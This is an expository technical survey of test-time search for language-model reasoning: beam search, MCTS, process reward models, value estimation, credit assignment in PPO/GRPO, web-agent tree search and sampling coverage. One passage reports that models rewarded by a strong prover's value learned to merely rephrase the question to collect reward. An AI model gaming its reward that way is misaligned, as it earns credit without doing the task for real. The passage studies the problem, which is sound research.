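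Step-level beam search uses the scorer while the model is still writing. In Snell and colleagues' version, the program samples N first steps, keeps the N/M with the highest scores and samples M continuations of each, which brings the number back to N. It repeats this until the solutions are complete. Take N = 4 and M = 2, and suppose the first steps are "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" (0.8), "2 × 12 = 24 per batch" (0.7), "4 + 2 = 6 dozen" (0.3) and "4 × 2 = 8 cookies" (0.2). The program keeps the first two. Their continuations are "8 × 12 = 96" (0.9), "8 × 10 = 80" (0.3), "4 × 24 = 96" (0.9) and "24 ÷ 16 = 1.5" (0.2). The program keeps the two lines that have reached 96, and the model then only has to divide by 16. The mistakes that took up half of the best-of-4 samples use only one step each here. But if the scorer had given the two bad first steps the highest scores, the program would have dropped both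 good lines and could not have returned to them.

MCTS can return to a line it has left. In the example below, the scorer's ratings replace rollouts. The search has two possible first steps, and the scorer initially rates the wrong one higher. The search uses the UCT rule with a constant of 1, and each simulation adds one step.

| Simulation | Step added | Score | Average after "8 dozen" | Average after "6 dozen" |
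|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 2 = 6 dozen | 0.6 | – | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | After "6 dozen": 72 cookies, so 4.5 each | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | After "8 dozen": 8 × 12 = 96 cookies | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 5 | After "96 cookies": 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

After two simulations, both first steps have the same exploration bonus, so the search follows the higher average and extends the wrong line. The poor score for sharing out half-cookies lowers that average, and the search switches to the other line, which a beam that kept only one first step would have discarded. MCTS relies on the scorer more than the other two procedures do, because every score influences where the model writes next. A single bad score does less harm than in beam search, but a scorer that repeatedly gives the same mistake high scores will direct most of the search towards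 it.

RAP's version is closer to the original MCTS because its rollouts continue to the end of the solution. At each step of a rollout, the model samples several candidates and the program takes the one with the highest quick reward. The language model also supplies the rewards, which include the probability it gives to a step, how often its repeated answers to a subquestion agree, and the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct.

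### Why judging steps can save work

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and each step the model writes has a 1/2 chance of being sound. A complete attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, so a program that samples whole solutions needs about a million attempts on average. If an exact verifier checks each step before the model continues, the program needs an average of two draws per step, or 40 in all.

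*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general formula. If a task has n steps, each draw fails with probability ε, and a check costs c times as much as a draw, the expected cost with a perfect step judge is

n(1 + c) / (1 − ε)

With n = 20 and ε = 0.5, this is 40 if checking takes no compute and 80 if a check takes as much compute as a draw. The saving depends heavily on how good the generator already is.

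| Chance that a step is sound | Whole attempts needed | Steps written in those attempts | Steps written with an exact judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 | About 21 million | 40 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 165 | 22 |
| 99% | 1.2 | 24 | 20 |

For a model that gets 99% of its steps right, judging steps saves almost nothing on a 20-step problem, but it becomes useful again on much longer tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tested a system on a 20-disk puzzle that required over a million consecutive correct steps. If one step in a thousand were wrong, the chance of getting through in a single attempt would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. The system completed the puzzle without an error by sampling each step several times and taking a vote before moving on. Voting replaced the judge, but it works only if the samples do not all make the same mistake.

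Some tasks are impractical unless the program can check partial work. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that for certain tasks with strings of D zeros and ones, any method without a checker for partial strings needs at least 2^(D−1) queries to the generator on average. The final condition can be as simple as requiring an even number of ones. The task is still hard because a query reveals nothing unless it exactly matches a hidden string, so the program cannot tell whether it is getting closer.

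The 20-step calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that a sound step always leaves a good chance of another sound step. In real problems, a step can be true without helping to solve the problem. The judge therefore has to recognise whether a step is useful as well as correct, which a rule that checks arithmetic cannot do.

### Early systems and their results

The first experiments used GSM8K, the Game of 24 and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. All three are now too easy for frontier models, so the results are useful for comparing methods but not for judging what current models can do.

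Cobbe and colleagues tested best-of-N with versions of GPT-3. They trained a generator on the GSM8K training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each one. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, then trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the program returned the one the second model scored highest. A model with 6 billion parameters using this method slightly outperformed a model about 30 times bigger, with 175 billion parameters, that wrote a single solution. The method helped only with enough training problems, and results worsened beyond 400 solutions per problem.

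Cobbe and colleagues trained the generator for only two passes through the data, because longer training made its 100 solutions too similar. AlphaGo's designers had met the same problem when their stronger but narrower policy was less useful in search. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small scorer did much better than a small generator with a large scorer. They suspected that the scorer often relied on rough signs of quality instead of checking the solution thoroughly. A scorer trained to predict the result after every token eventually did better than one trained to predict it only at the end, even though both only ranked finished solutions.

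Tree of Thoughts evaluated solutions while they were still incomplete. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 both to propose steps and to judge them, with no extra training. Asked to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rated whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times for each candidate. The program kept the five best candidates at each of three steps. In this example, 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

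On 100 fairly hard games, this search solved 74%, compared with 4% for a single chain of thought and 9% for a majority vote among 100 chains. The search still solved 45% when it kept only one candidate at each step. For 49% of the games, at least one of 100 independent chains was correct, so even a perfect judge of finished solutions would have solved fewer games than the tree search. About 60% of the single chains had failed by the end of the first step, which explains why checking that step helped so much.

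The Game of 24 is an unusually favourable test. Each state is a short list of numbers, and each move is an arithmetic operation on two of them. There are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 ways to play a game, so an ordinary program can try them all. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) later improved on the search itself, and reports 81% on the puzzle with fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts. Its search can follow a promising line to the end without first filling in each level of the tree.

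Hao and colleagues' results with RAP also depended on how closely the task resembled a game. In Blocksworld, RAP with 20 simulations used LLaMA-33B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, to solve 88% of the four-move problems and 42% of the six-move problems. With a chain of thought, the same model solved 2% of the four-move problems and none of the six-move problems, while GPT-4 solved 63% and 40%. But Blocksworld has rules that determine the valid moves, and RAP rewarded states for the number of goal conditions they met. GSM8K has no such rules or goal conditions, and ten simulations of RAP scored 48.6% on it, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote among ten chains of thought.

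Feng and colleagues replaced the prompted evaluator with a trained one, as in AlphaZero. With the same trained generator and search, the success rate on the Game of 24 was 21.0% when GPT-3.5 evaluated the steps and 64.8% when a trained model with 7 billion parameters did. They also corrected earlier comparisons, which had counted finished solutions and ignored the text that a tree search generates and discards. Apart from the single solution, the methods in the table below had roughly similar token budgets, though sampling used somewhat more tokens on two tasks. PrOntoQA is a set of logic puzzles, and the chess figures are win rates.

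| Task | Single solution | Several samples, scorer chooses | Keep the best-scored step | AlphaZero-style MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 51.9% |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% | 50.6% | 64.8% | 63.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 48.8% | 83.2% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Chess endgames | 58.1% | 73.8% | 67.8% | 96.9% |

On word problems, tree search was no better than sampling several solutions and using the scorer to choose one. MCTS had its largest advantage over both alternatives in chess endgames, where trees were up to 50 moves deep. The comparison supports tree search for long tasks with clear rules, but gives little reason to use it on short word problems.

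Snell and colleagues compared the procedures on 500 MATH problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a process reward model. They also tested lookahead search, which generates up to k more steps before scoring each candidate in a beam. They considered it representative of MCTS with a scorer that is already trained, since it looks ahead but drops the random exploration. They counted it as using k + 1 times as much compute as beam search to account for the extra text.

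Beam search clearly beat best-of-N on small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and by 256 samples it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same amount of computation. These results are averages, and they varied with the difficulty of the problem. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. Beam search helped at the third and fourth levels, but at the two easiest levels its results got worse as the budget grew. No method made much progress at the hardest level. By choosing the procedure according to difficulty, they could nearly match best-of-N with a quarter of the computation, for example with 16 samples instead of 64. This does not include the computation needed to estimate the difficulty.

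Later experiments confirm how much beam search depends on its scorer. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compared two scorers using the same three models and the same search. With a process reward model, widening the beam from one to four raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points, and the weakest model gained most. When the score was the probability the model assigned to its own text, the same widening left one model's accuracy flat and lowered the other two by 3.9 and 5.4 points. With a good scorer, search can make up for a model's small size. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters, guided by a process reward model, was about as accurate as one with 32 billion on three mathematics datasets.

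### Agents that act on websites

A program that searches over text can return to an earlier state by copying it. An agent that clicks links and fills in forms changes something outside its own text, so it can try a second option only if it can restore the earlier page.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) tested search on working copies of shopping, forum and other websites. The program keeps a queue of pages it has reached. It takes the most promising page and asks a model to judge from screenshots whether the agent has succeeded (1 point), is on the way to success (0.5) or has failed (0). The page's score is the average of 20 judgments. The program then tries up to five actions from that page and adds the resulting pages to the queue. When a score is high enough, or after 20 pages, the agent goes to the best page found.

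With GPT-4o as the agent, search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, which involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. On a subset of 200 tasks, the rate was 24.5% without search and 37.0% with it, but only 28.5% when search used a single judgment per page. Replacing the judging model with the benchmark's own exact test of success raised the rate to 43.5%, so better judging would have helped, but most tasks would still have failed. When the agent ran the whole task several times and the best attempt was picked, the rate levelled off at about 30%.

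To go back, the program resets the website and repeats every action that led to the earlier page. The browser's back button is not enough, because it can lose the scroll position or text typed into a form. Each return takes time, and Koh and colleagues saved some of it by giving a new page its parent's score until the search visited it. The whole procedure could require up to 20 times as many model calls as acting without search.

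Resetting works on a copy of an online shop, but on a real one the agent may already have placed an order that resetting can't cancel. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise actions that are hard to undo, so that the search can avoid them. They expect search to be easier in work such as programming or editing a spreadsheet, where the program can restore an earlier version.

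## What a score on an unfinished solution means

Beam search and MCTS have to score unfinished solutions. Researchers call such a score a value, a reward or a judgment of correctness, often without distinguishing them. These are different quantities, and the same text can score high on one and low on another.

### Five quantities

Write s for the text so far, a for the next step, and (s, a) for the text including that step. A finished solution y has the result R(y) = 1 if its answer is right and R(y) = 0 if it is wrong. The symbol π stands for the generator's policy. Then:

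- Step correctness: C(s, a) = 1 if step a is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and 0 otherwise.
- Policy value: V^π(s, a) = the probability that R(y) = 1 if π writes the rest of the solution.
- Best-continuation value: V*(s, a) = the largest R(y) among all solutions that begin with (s, a). It is 1 if any continuation succeeds.
- Advantage: A^π(s, a) = V^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the change in the chance of success that the step brings.
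- Finished-solution score: R(y) itself if the right answer is on file, and otherwise an outcome reward model's estimate of the probability that R(y) = 1.

A game program's value network estimates how a game will end if a particular policy chooses the moves. AlphaGo's network predicted who would win if both sides used the policy that AlphaGo had improved through self-play, which may differ from who would win with perfect play. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from games in which a search chose the moves, so its estimates were for a stronger player, but still not for perfect play.

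Extra sampling moves a program's chance of success from the policy value towards the best-continuation value. If the program draws K continuations from (s, a) and can recognise a right answer, it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − V^π(s, a))^K. For a policy value of 0.3, that is 0.76 with four continuations and 0.997 with 16. The more continuations a search can draw, the less reason it has to reject a partial solution for its low policy value.

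### Two hard cases

Suppose a model is solving the problem in which 16 people share four batches of two dozen cookies, and after writing "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" it has an 80% chance of reaching the right answer. The table compares three possible next steps, with invented probabilities. The step "8 × 10 = 80 cookies" is wrong, but the model repairs the mistake 30% of the time. The other two steps are correct but make no progress toward the answer. One repeats part of the question, and the other introduces a unit (a gross is 12 dozen) that tends to confuse the model.

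| Quantity | "8 × 10 = 80 cookies" | "16 people will share them" | "That is two thirds of a gross" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy value | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Best-continuation value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Finished solutions with R(y) = 1 | 30% | 80% | 30% |

Policy value and advantage do not distinguish the wrong step from the confusing one. Correctness does, but a step that only repeats the question gets the maximum correctness score. The best-continuation value is the same for all three steps.

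The advantage of a step also depends on the model's chance of success before it. If that chance were only 20% before the wrong step and 30% after it, the advantage would be +0.1. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can happen in practice, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer.

Which quantity to use depends on the purpose. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) distinguishes errors in the final answer from errors in the reasoning. It recommends judging by outcomes when a program or a user can reliably check the answer. When the reasoning must also be sound, as in teaching, feedback on the steps is more useful.

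### Taking back a mistake

In chess, no later move can undo a blunder such as losing the queen for nothing, and a won game may become a lost one even with perfect play from then on. In text, a wrong sentence also stays in the state, but the next sentence can withdraw it.

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) build on this difference in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, treating a line of reasoning as a growing set of established results. New text can add to the set but never removes anything from it, because the model can always go back to an earlier result. On this view, the best-continuation value of a solvable problem stays at 1 after any mistake, as long as the model has room to keep writing. This value would be the ideal guide in chess, but it hardly distinguishes one text from another when the model can revise its work.

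A model may not recover from a mistake even when it can. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a solution in which the model correctly derived sin²x = 0 for one case and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The model could have withdrawn the claim but almost never did, and in the paper's rollouts the claim reduced the chance of success by 0.992.

When steps are labeled by the first error, every mistake counts as final. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which annotators look for the first significant error. Uesato and colleagues define this as a step that is incorrect, or that rules out a correct solution unless the model revises that step. All earlier steps are then labeled "correct" and all later ones "incorrect".

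*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally states the underlying assumption that a solution's answer is right if and only if all its steps are correct. Any step that appears in a correct solution is therefore correct, so a step's correctness is the same as its best-continuation value.

First-error labels, which mark the first wrong step and every step after it as incorrect, mislabel solutions in which the model corrects itself. Suppose the model writes "8 × 10 = 80", then "no, a dozen is 12, so 96", and then "96 ÷ 16 = 6". Only the first step is wrong and the answer is right, but the labels would also mark the repair and the final division as incorrect. A scorer trained on many such examples would learn to penalise models for correcting themselves.

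### How a scorer learns from labels

An outcome reward model and a process reward model can use the same training formula. The scorer reads some text and returns a number r between 0 and 1, which training compares with a label t of 0 or 1:

loss = −[t · log r + (1 − t) · log(1 − r)]

If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. An outcome model uses the result of the whole solution as its label. A process model has a label for each step, and its loss is the sum of the losses for the steps.

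The training labels, not the formula, determine which of the five quantities the scorer learns. If 30% of the training examples with a given text have the label 1, a score of 0.3 gives the lowest average loss, whatever the label means. A process model therefore learns correctness if its labels mark correctness, and policy value if they record whether the generator went on to succeed.

One version of Cobbe and colleagues' outcome model predicts the final result after every token. By the same reasoning, its best prediction for an unfinished solution is the generator's policy value, which is how often the generator succeeds after a beginning like this one.

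### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark the steps of MATH solutions as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct and reasonable, while a positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

At first, the labellers judged several alternatives for each step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very little progress. Lightman and colleagues then switched to solutions the model had already finished, and the labellers stopped at the first negative step.

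Labelling a solution only up to its first mistake saves work, but it gives the scorer no examples of a model recovering from a mistake. The rule for scoring whole solutions also penalizes recovery. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive and multiplying the probabilities that the steps were correct. Under this rule, a solution whose four steps have probabilities of 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 scores only 0.04, even if the third step repairs the second and the answer is right.

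The choice of solutions to label introduces another bias. To get more information from each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly had people label solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. In the main phase, only 13% of the solutions reached the correct answer, though 74% of the steps were correct. In a smaller simulation, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on random solutions. But it also made the training data unlike the generator's ordinary output.

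Human labels for each step nevertheless produced a useful scorer. When it chose among 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams, 72.9% of its choices were right, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues had found that step-level and final-answer feedback led to similarly accurate final answers on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues think this was because the earlier experiment used much less step-level feedback.

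### Labels from rollouts

Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced human labellers with repeated sampling. After each step, a model they call the completer writes N continuations, and a program compares their answers with the one on file. They tested two kinds of label:

soft label = number of right answers / N
hard label = 1 if at least one answer is right, and 0 otherwise

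The soft label estimates the completer's policy value. The hard label falls, on average, between the policy value and the best-continuation value, depending on N, the number of completions sampled. If the completer recovers from a wrong step and reaches the correct answer 30% of the time, that step has a 76% chance of getting a hard label of 1 with N = 4, and a 94% chance with N = 8.

*Math-Shepherd* checked the method against 160 hand-labelled steps from GSM8K. With N = 4 and a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. Agreement fell as N increased, probably because more bad steps led to a right answer by luck. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones as N increased, but scorers trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

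Rollout labels also depend on which model completes the solution. In the same tests, labels were more accurate when the completer was larger or had trained on the same questions. But a strong completer can correctly finish solutions that the generator could not, so the label overstates the generator's chances. Because the program checks only the final answer, it also counts a continuation as a success if two errors cancel out.

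Small samples also make the labels noisy. If the true value is 0.3, an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 8), or about 0.16. Setlur and colleagues found that it was better to cover more solutions with fewer rollouts per step when the budget was small, and to reduce the noise with more rollouts per step when it was larger.

### Labels for progress

Setlur and colleagues think a step's score should reflect its advantage, because value mixes the quality of the step with the promise of the text before it. Suppose that the latest step takes one line of reasoning from 0.60 to 0.55 and another from 0.30 to 0.50. A beam with room for one line keeps the declining line if it ranks by value, and the improving line if it ranks by advantage. Setlur and colleagues combine the two:

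score = V^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

Here μ is the policy of a separate prover, whose rollouts measure the advantage, and α sets its weight.

The choice of prover also biases the score. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any partial solution and a very weak one almost never succeeds, so either gives nearly every step an advantage of about zero. Using the generator as its own prover adds nothing to reinforcement learning, which already credits steps by the generator's own advantages.

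One useful prover is the generator with best-of-K sampling. If a step raises the generator's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3, it raises the chance with best-of-4 from 0.34 to 0.76, assuming a perfect judge. The step's advantage is then about 0.42 instead of 0.2. With best-of-32, the chance rises only from 0.97 to almost 1, an advantage of about 0.03. In search experiments with a small model, Setlur and colleagues got better results with best-of-4 than with best-of-2 or best-of-32.

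They also tried rewarding each step by its value under a strong prover, without subtracting the value before the step. The trained models only rephrased the question. The prover could still solve the problem after the rephrasing, so a step that made no progress earned a high reward.

An advantage is harder to measure than a value because it combines the noise of two estimates. If the chance of success is near 0.5, measuring an advantage of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 800 rollouts starting before the step and 800 starting after it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) uses relative progress in rollout scores to label the steps of a model that writes software tests. Human reviewers checked 450 labels and corrected 46, about 10%.

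Fu and colleagues measure progress without rollouts, by counting how many intermediate results from a reference solution the model has reached. A simple count would favour the reference solution's route. With five such results, a failed attempt that reached four would score higher than a correct solution that took another route and reached only two. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues give credit for all five as soon as the model reaches the answer.

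In *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) give a zero to every step that did not contribute to the answer. Their model names the earlier steps that each new step depends on, and a program traces these dependencies back from the answer. The method relies on the model to name the dependencies correctly, and it can label steps only after the solution is complete.

### How accurate the learned values are

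Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training language models by reinforcement learning, uses a value network to estimate the policy value after each token. Training makes a token more likely if it led to a better result than the network had estimated. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested such a network with a 7-billion-parameter generator on MATH. It used the average result of 256 rollouts from each step as the true value. The standard error of this average is at most about 0.03.

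The network's accuracy improved during training, but at its best only 65% of its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. Averages of a few fresh rollouts, nine by default, were that close 70–90% of the time. The network also often gave high values to texts from which the model almost never succeeded.

The network did even worse at comparing steps, which a search needs it to do. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps little more often than chance. Its explained variance, a standard measure of fit, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which had suggested that it was well trained. But a network can score well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot compare two steps in the same problem. Most steps also barely change the chance of success, so the differences it has to detect are small.

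In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo's value network was nearly as accurate as averaging rollouts by a strong policy. This may be partly because its designers trained it on only one position per game, to stop it from memorising results. PPO trains its value network on every token of a solution, with the same final result as the target. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the network's errors grew towards the end of a solution. They suspect that it memorises the early steps, which resemble its training data, and generalises poorly to the more varied later ones.

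*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a more general difficulty. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a scorer constantly has to judge states it never saw in training. Even a small change of wording creates a new state and can change the score substantially.

*TPPO* reports similar problems in a newer 8-billion-parameter model. The paper estimates the chance of success at nine points in each solution, using 128 rollouts per point, and checks whether the value network predicted the direction of change from one point to the next. The network was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. The chance of success fell by 0.992 at the mistaken claim about x = 0, but the network predicted a rise of 0.036.

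They then designed a network around the way a step changes the chance of success. By Bayes' rule, if V is the policy value before step a and V′ is the value after it,

log(V′ / (1 − V′)) − log(V / (1 − V)) = log(Pr(a | s, success) / Pr(a | s, failure))

A step therefore lowers the chance of success if it is more common in failed solutions than in successful ones. In the cookie example, the chance falls from 0.8 to 0.3, which means the step is about nine times as common in failed solutions as in successful ones. The new network estimates the change in value at each token and adds up these changes, whereas a standard network estimates each value separately.

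This design raised accuracy on the direction of change from 50.7% to 52.7% with the generator held fixed. That is still close to chance, but using the new network in training raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. The gains may come partly from better estimates overall, since the network's values on test problems were closer to the rollout averages at every position.

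Both experiments tested networks that learn from one result per solution while the generator keeps changing, so the figures do not carry over directly to process reward models, which can learn from many rollouts per step. A fixed process reward model's scores become less reliable as training changes the generator. Jin, Zhou and colleagues therefore train the scorer alongside the generator in *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search* (2025). The scorer learns to distinguish steps in a collection of correct solutions from steps the generator currently writes, so its score measures resemblance to those correct solutions and does not directly estimate any of the five quantities.

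Benchmark results for process models depend on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a scorer on labels from the proof checker Lean, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first error, counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. Across three checkpoints from one training run, the scorer reported an error too early by ProcessBench's standard 158, then 236, then 379 times. *LeanPRM* suggests that the different definitions explain most of the scorer's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly.

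Its labels can also be wrong for other reasons. In one example, Lean rejected a mathematically sound step because the formal translation named a library theorem in the wrong form. In another, the solution explicitly tried a candidate that did not work, and the labels marked the steps of that attempt as incorrect.

### Why many training methods dropped the value network

Besides being inaccurate, a value network is usually about as large as the generator. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it takes an extra 112 gigabytes of memory in training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and the related method DAPO don't use a value network. They have the model write several solutions to the same problem and compare each solution's score with the group's average. If right solutions score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get a credit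 of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. GRPO then divides these credits by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58.

The group's average estimates the policy value at the start of the solution. These methods don't estimate the value at intermediate points, so every token in a solution gets the same credit. If the model makes a mistake and repairs it, both steps earn the same reward, and if a later error ruins a solution, the sound early steps are penalized too. With enough samples, these errors in credit tend to even out because harmful steps appear more often in failed solutions. Jin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong results with only outcome-based or rule-based rewards.

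More accurate credit for individual steps can still help. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept PPO but replaced its value network with nine rollouts from each step, which was possible because a program can restart a text from any point. With the 7-billion-parameter model, each round of training took up to twice as long, but the new method reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time and finished with higher accuracy than either PPO or GRPO.

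Rollouts take more compute as solutions get longer and more numerous. *TPPO* generated about 5.9 million continuations to check value estimates at five stages of two training runs, even with only 64 problems and nine points in each solution.

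## Which solutions the generator can reach

Even a perfect evaluator can only choose among the steps that the generator proposes. This is hardly a restriction in a board game, because the rules define every legal move. In written reasoning, the generator has to produce the candidate steps itself, and it may never write the one that solves the problem.

### Steps that cannot be listed

UCT's convergence depends on a complete list of moves, because the exploration bonus can return the search only to listed moves. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, for example, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove their results about UCT for a finite set of actions, each of which the program tries once at the start. In PUCT, a low prior delays a listed move but doesn't exclude it.

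A search over sentences starts from a sample instead. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style search in which the model writes w candidate sentences at each new state. The program rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and uses them as priors. If six candidates have a combined probability of 0.3, for example, each prior is about 3.3 times the original probability. Any other sentence the model could have written gets a prior of zero, and further visits to that state don't change this.

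With w = 6, a sentence that the model writes 1% of the time has a 6% chance of entering the tree. With w = 50, the chance is 39%. The risk of missing every correct solution grows with the number of steps. Suppose that a solution takes eight sentences and that, at every state, one in ten of the sentences the model writes is a correct next step. A full tree with six samples per state then has only about a 1% chance of containing a correct solution, while with 50 samples the chance is more than 99%. This may partly explain why Feng and colleagues' search did so much better on the Game of 24 with 50 candidates per state than with six.

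The convergence result therefore still applies to text, but only to the tree that the program has sampled. With enough simulations, the search finds the best solution in that tree, even if none of the solutions there is right. A program could draw new sentences each time it returns to a state, but a sentence with a 1% probability takes 100 draws on average to appear. Each draw requires running the model, while listing a legal chess move takes almost no computation.

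If each step is a single token, the program can list all the options, since the vocabulary is finite. It then satisfies the theorem's assumption, but the tree is so large that the guarantee has no practical use. Many programs also sample only from the most likely tokens, such as those that together make up 95% of the probability. These programs cannot produce some texts, however many samples they draw.

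Some language tasks come with a list of valid actions. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, point to text-based games, where the game supplies the list. In open problems, the model has to write the candidate actions itself.

### Coverage and repeated sampling

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the generator makes N independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

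1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per attempt (p) | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem, on tasks including MATH, competition programming problems (CodeContests) and real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite). The models are old now, but the results show how much coverage sampling alone can achieve.

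| Task | Model | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| CodeContests | Pythia, all eight sizes | 0 | 0 (10,000 samples) |

On SWE-bench Lite, the best system of the time solved 43% of the problems in a single attempt. Repeated sampling could save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. These savings require a way to recognise the successful attempt, which the software's own tests provided.

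The 57% figure for Pythia-160M, a very small model, probably overstates its ability. On MATH, Brown and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so 10,000 attempts gave the model many chances to guess correctly. The Pythia models' scores of zero on CodeContests don't prove that they can't solve the problems, because a model that fails 10,000 times in a row on a problem could still have as high as about a 1 in 3,300 chance of success on each attempt. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

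Coverage for k samples was estimated by drawing a larger number N, counting the C correct ones, and calculating the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one correct sample. With N = 10, C = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets, and 56 of them contain no correct sample, so the estimate is 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k as p would give 67%. That method gives estimates that are too low on average, because the formula rises less steeply as p increases.

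The formula errs in the other direction, overestimating coverage, when p is an average over different problems. Suppose a model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half never. Its average success rate is 10%, for which the formula predicts 65% coverage after ten attempts and nearly 100% after a hundred. Actual coverage is 45% and 50%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that using an average rate in the formula always gives an upper bound on coverage, and that coverage levels off at the share of problems the model has some chance of solving.

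Differences in difficulty also explain the shape of the coverage curves. On a single problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with N. Across many problems, however, the unsolved share often shrinks only as a power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace this to a tail of problems with very small p. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls in proportion to N^(−b). When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(N + 1). When b is 0.3, many more problems have very small p, and taking ten times as many samples only halves the unsolved share. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law and uses it to calculate coverage for a given cost.

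Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential pattern on individual MATH problems. Using artificial data, they also showed that fitting the distribution of p predicts the exponent b with about a tenth of the error that comes from fitting the coverage curve directly. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests such forecasts by using 10,000 samples in total, spread over all the problems, to predict coverage at 10,000 samples per problem.

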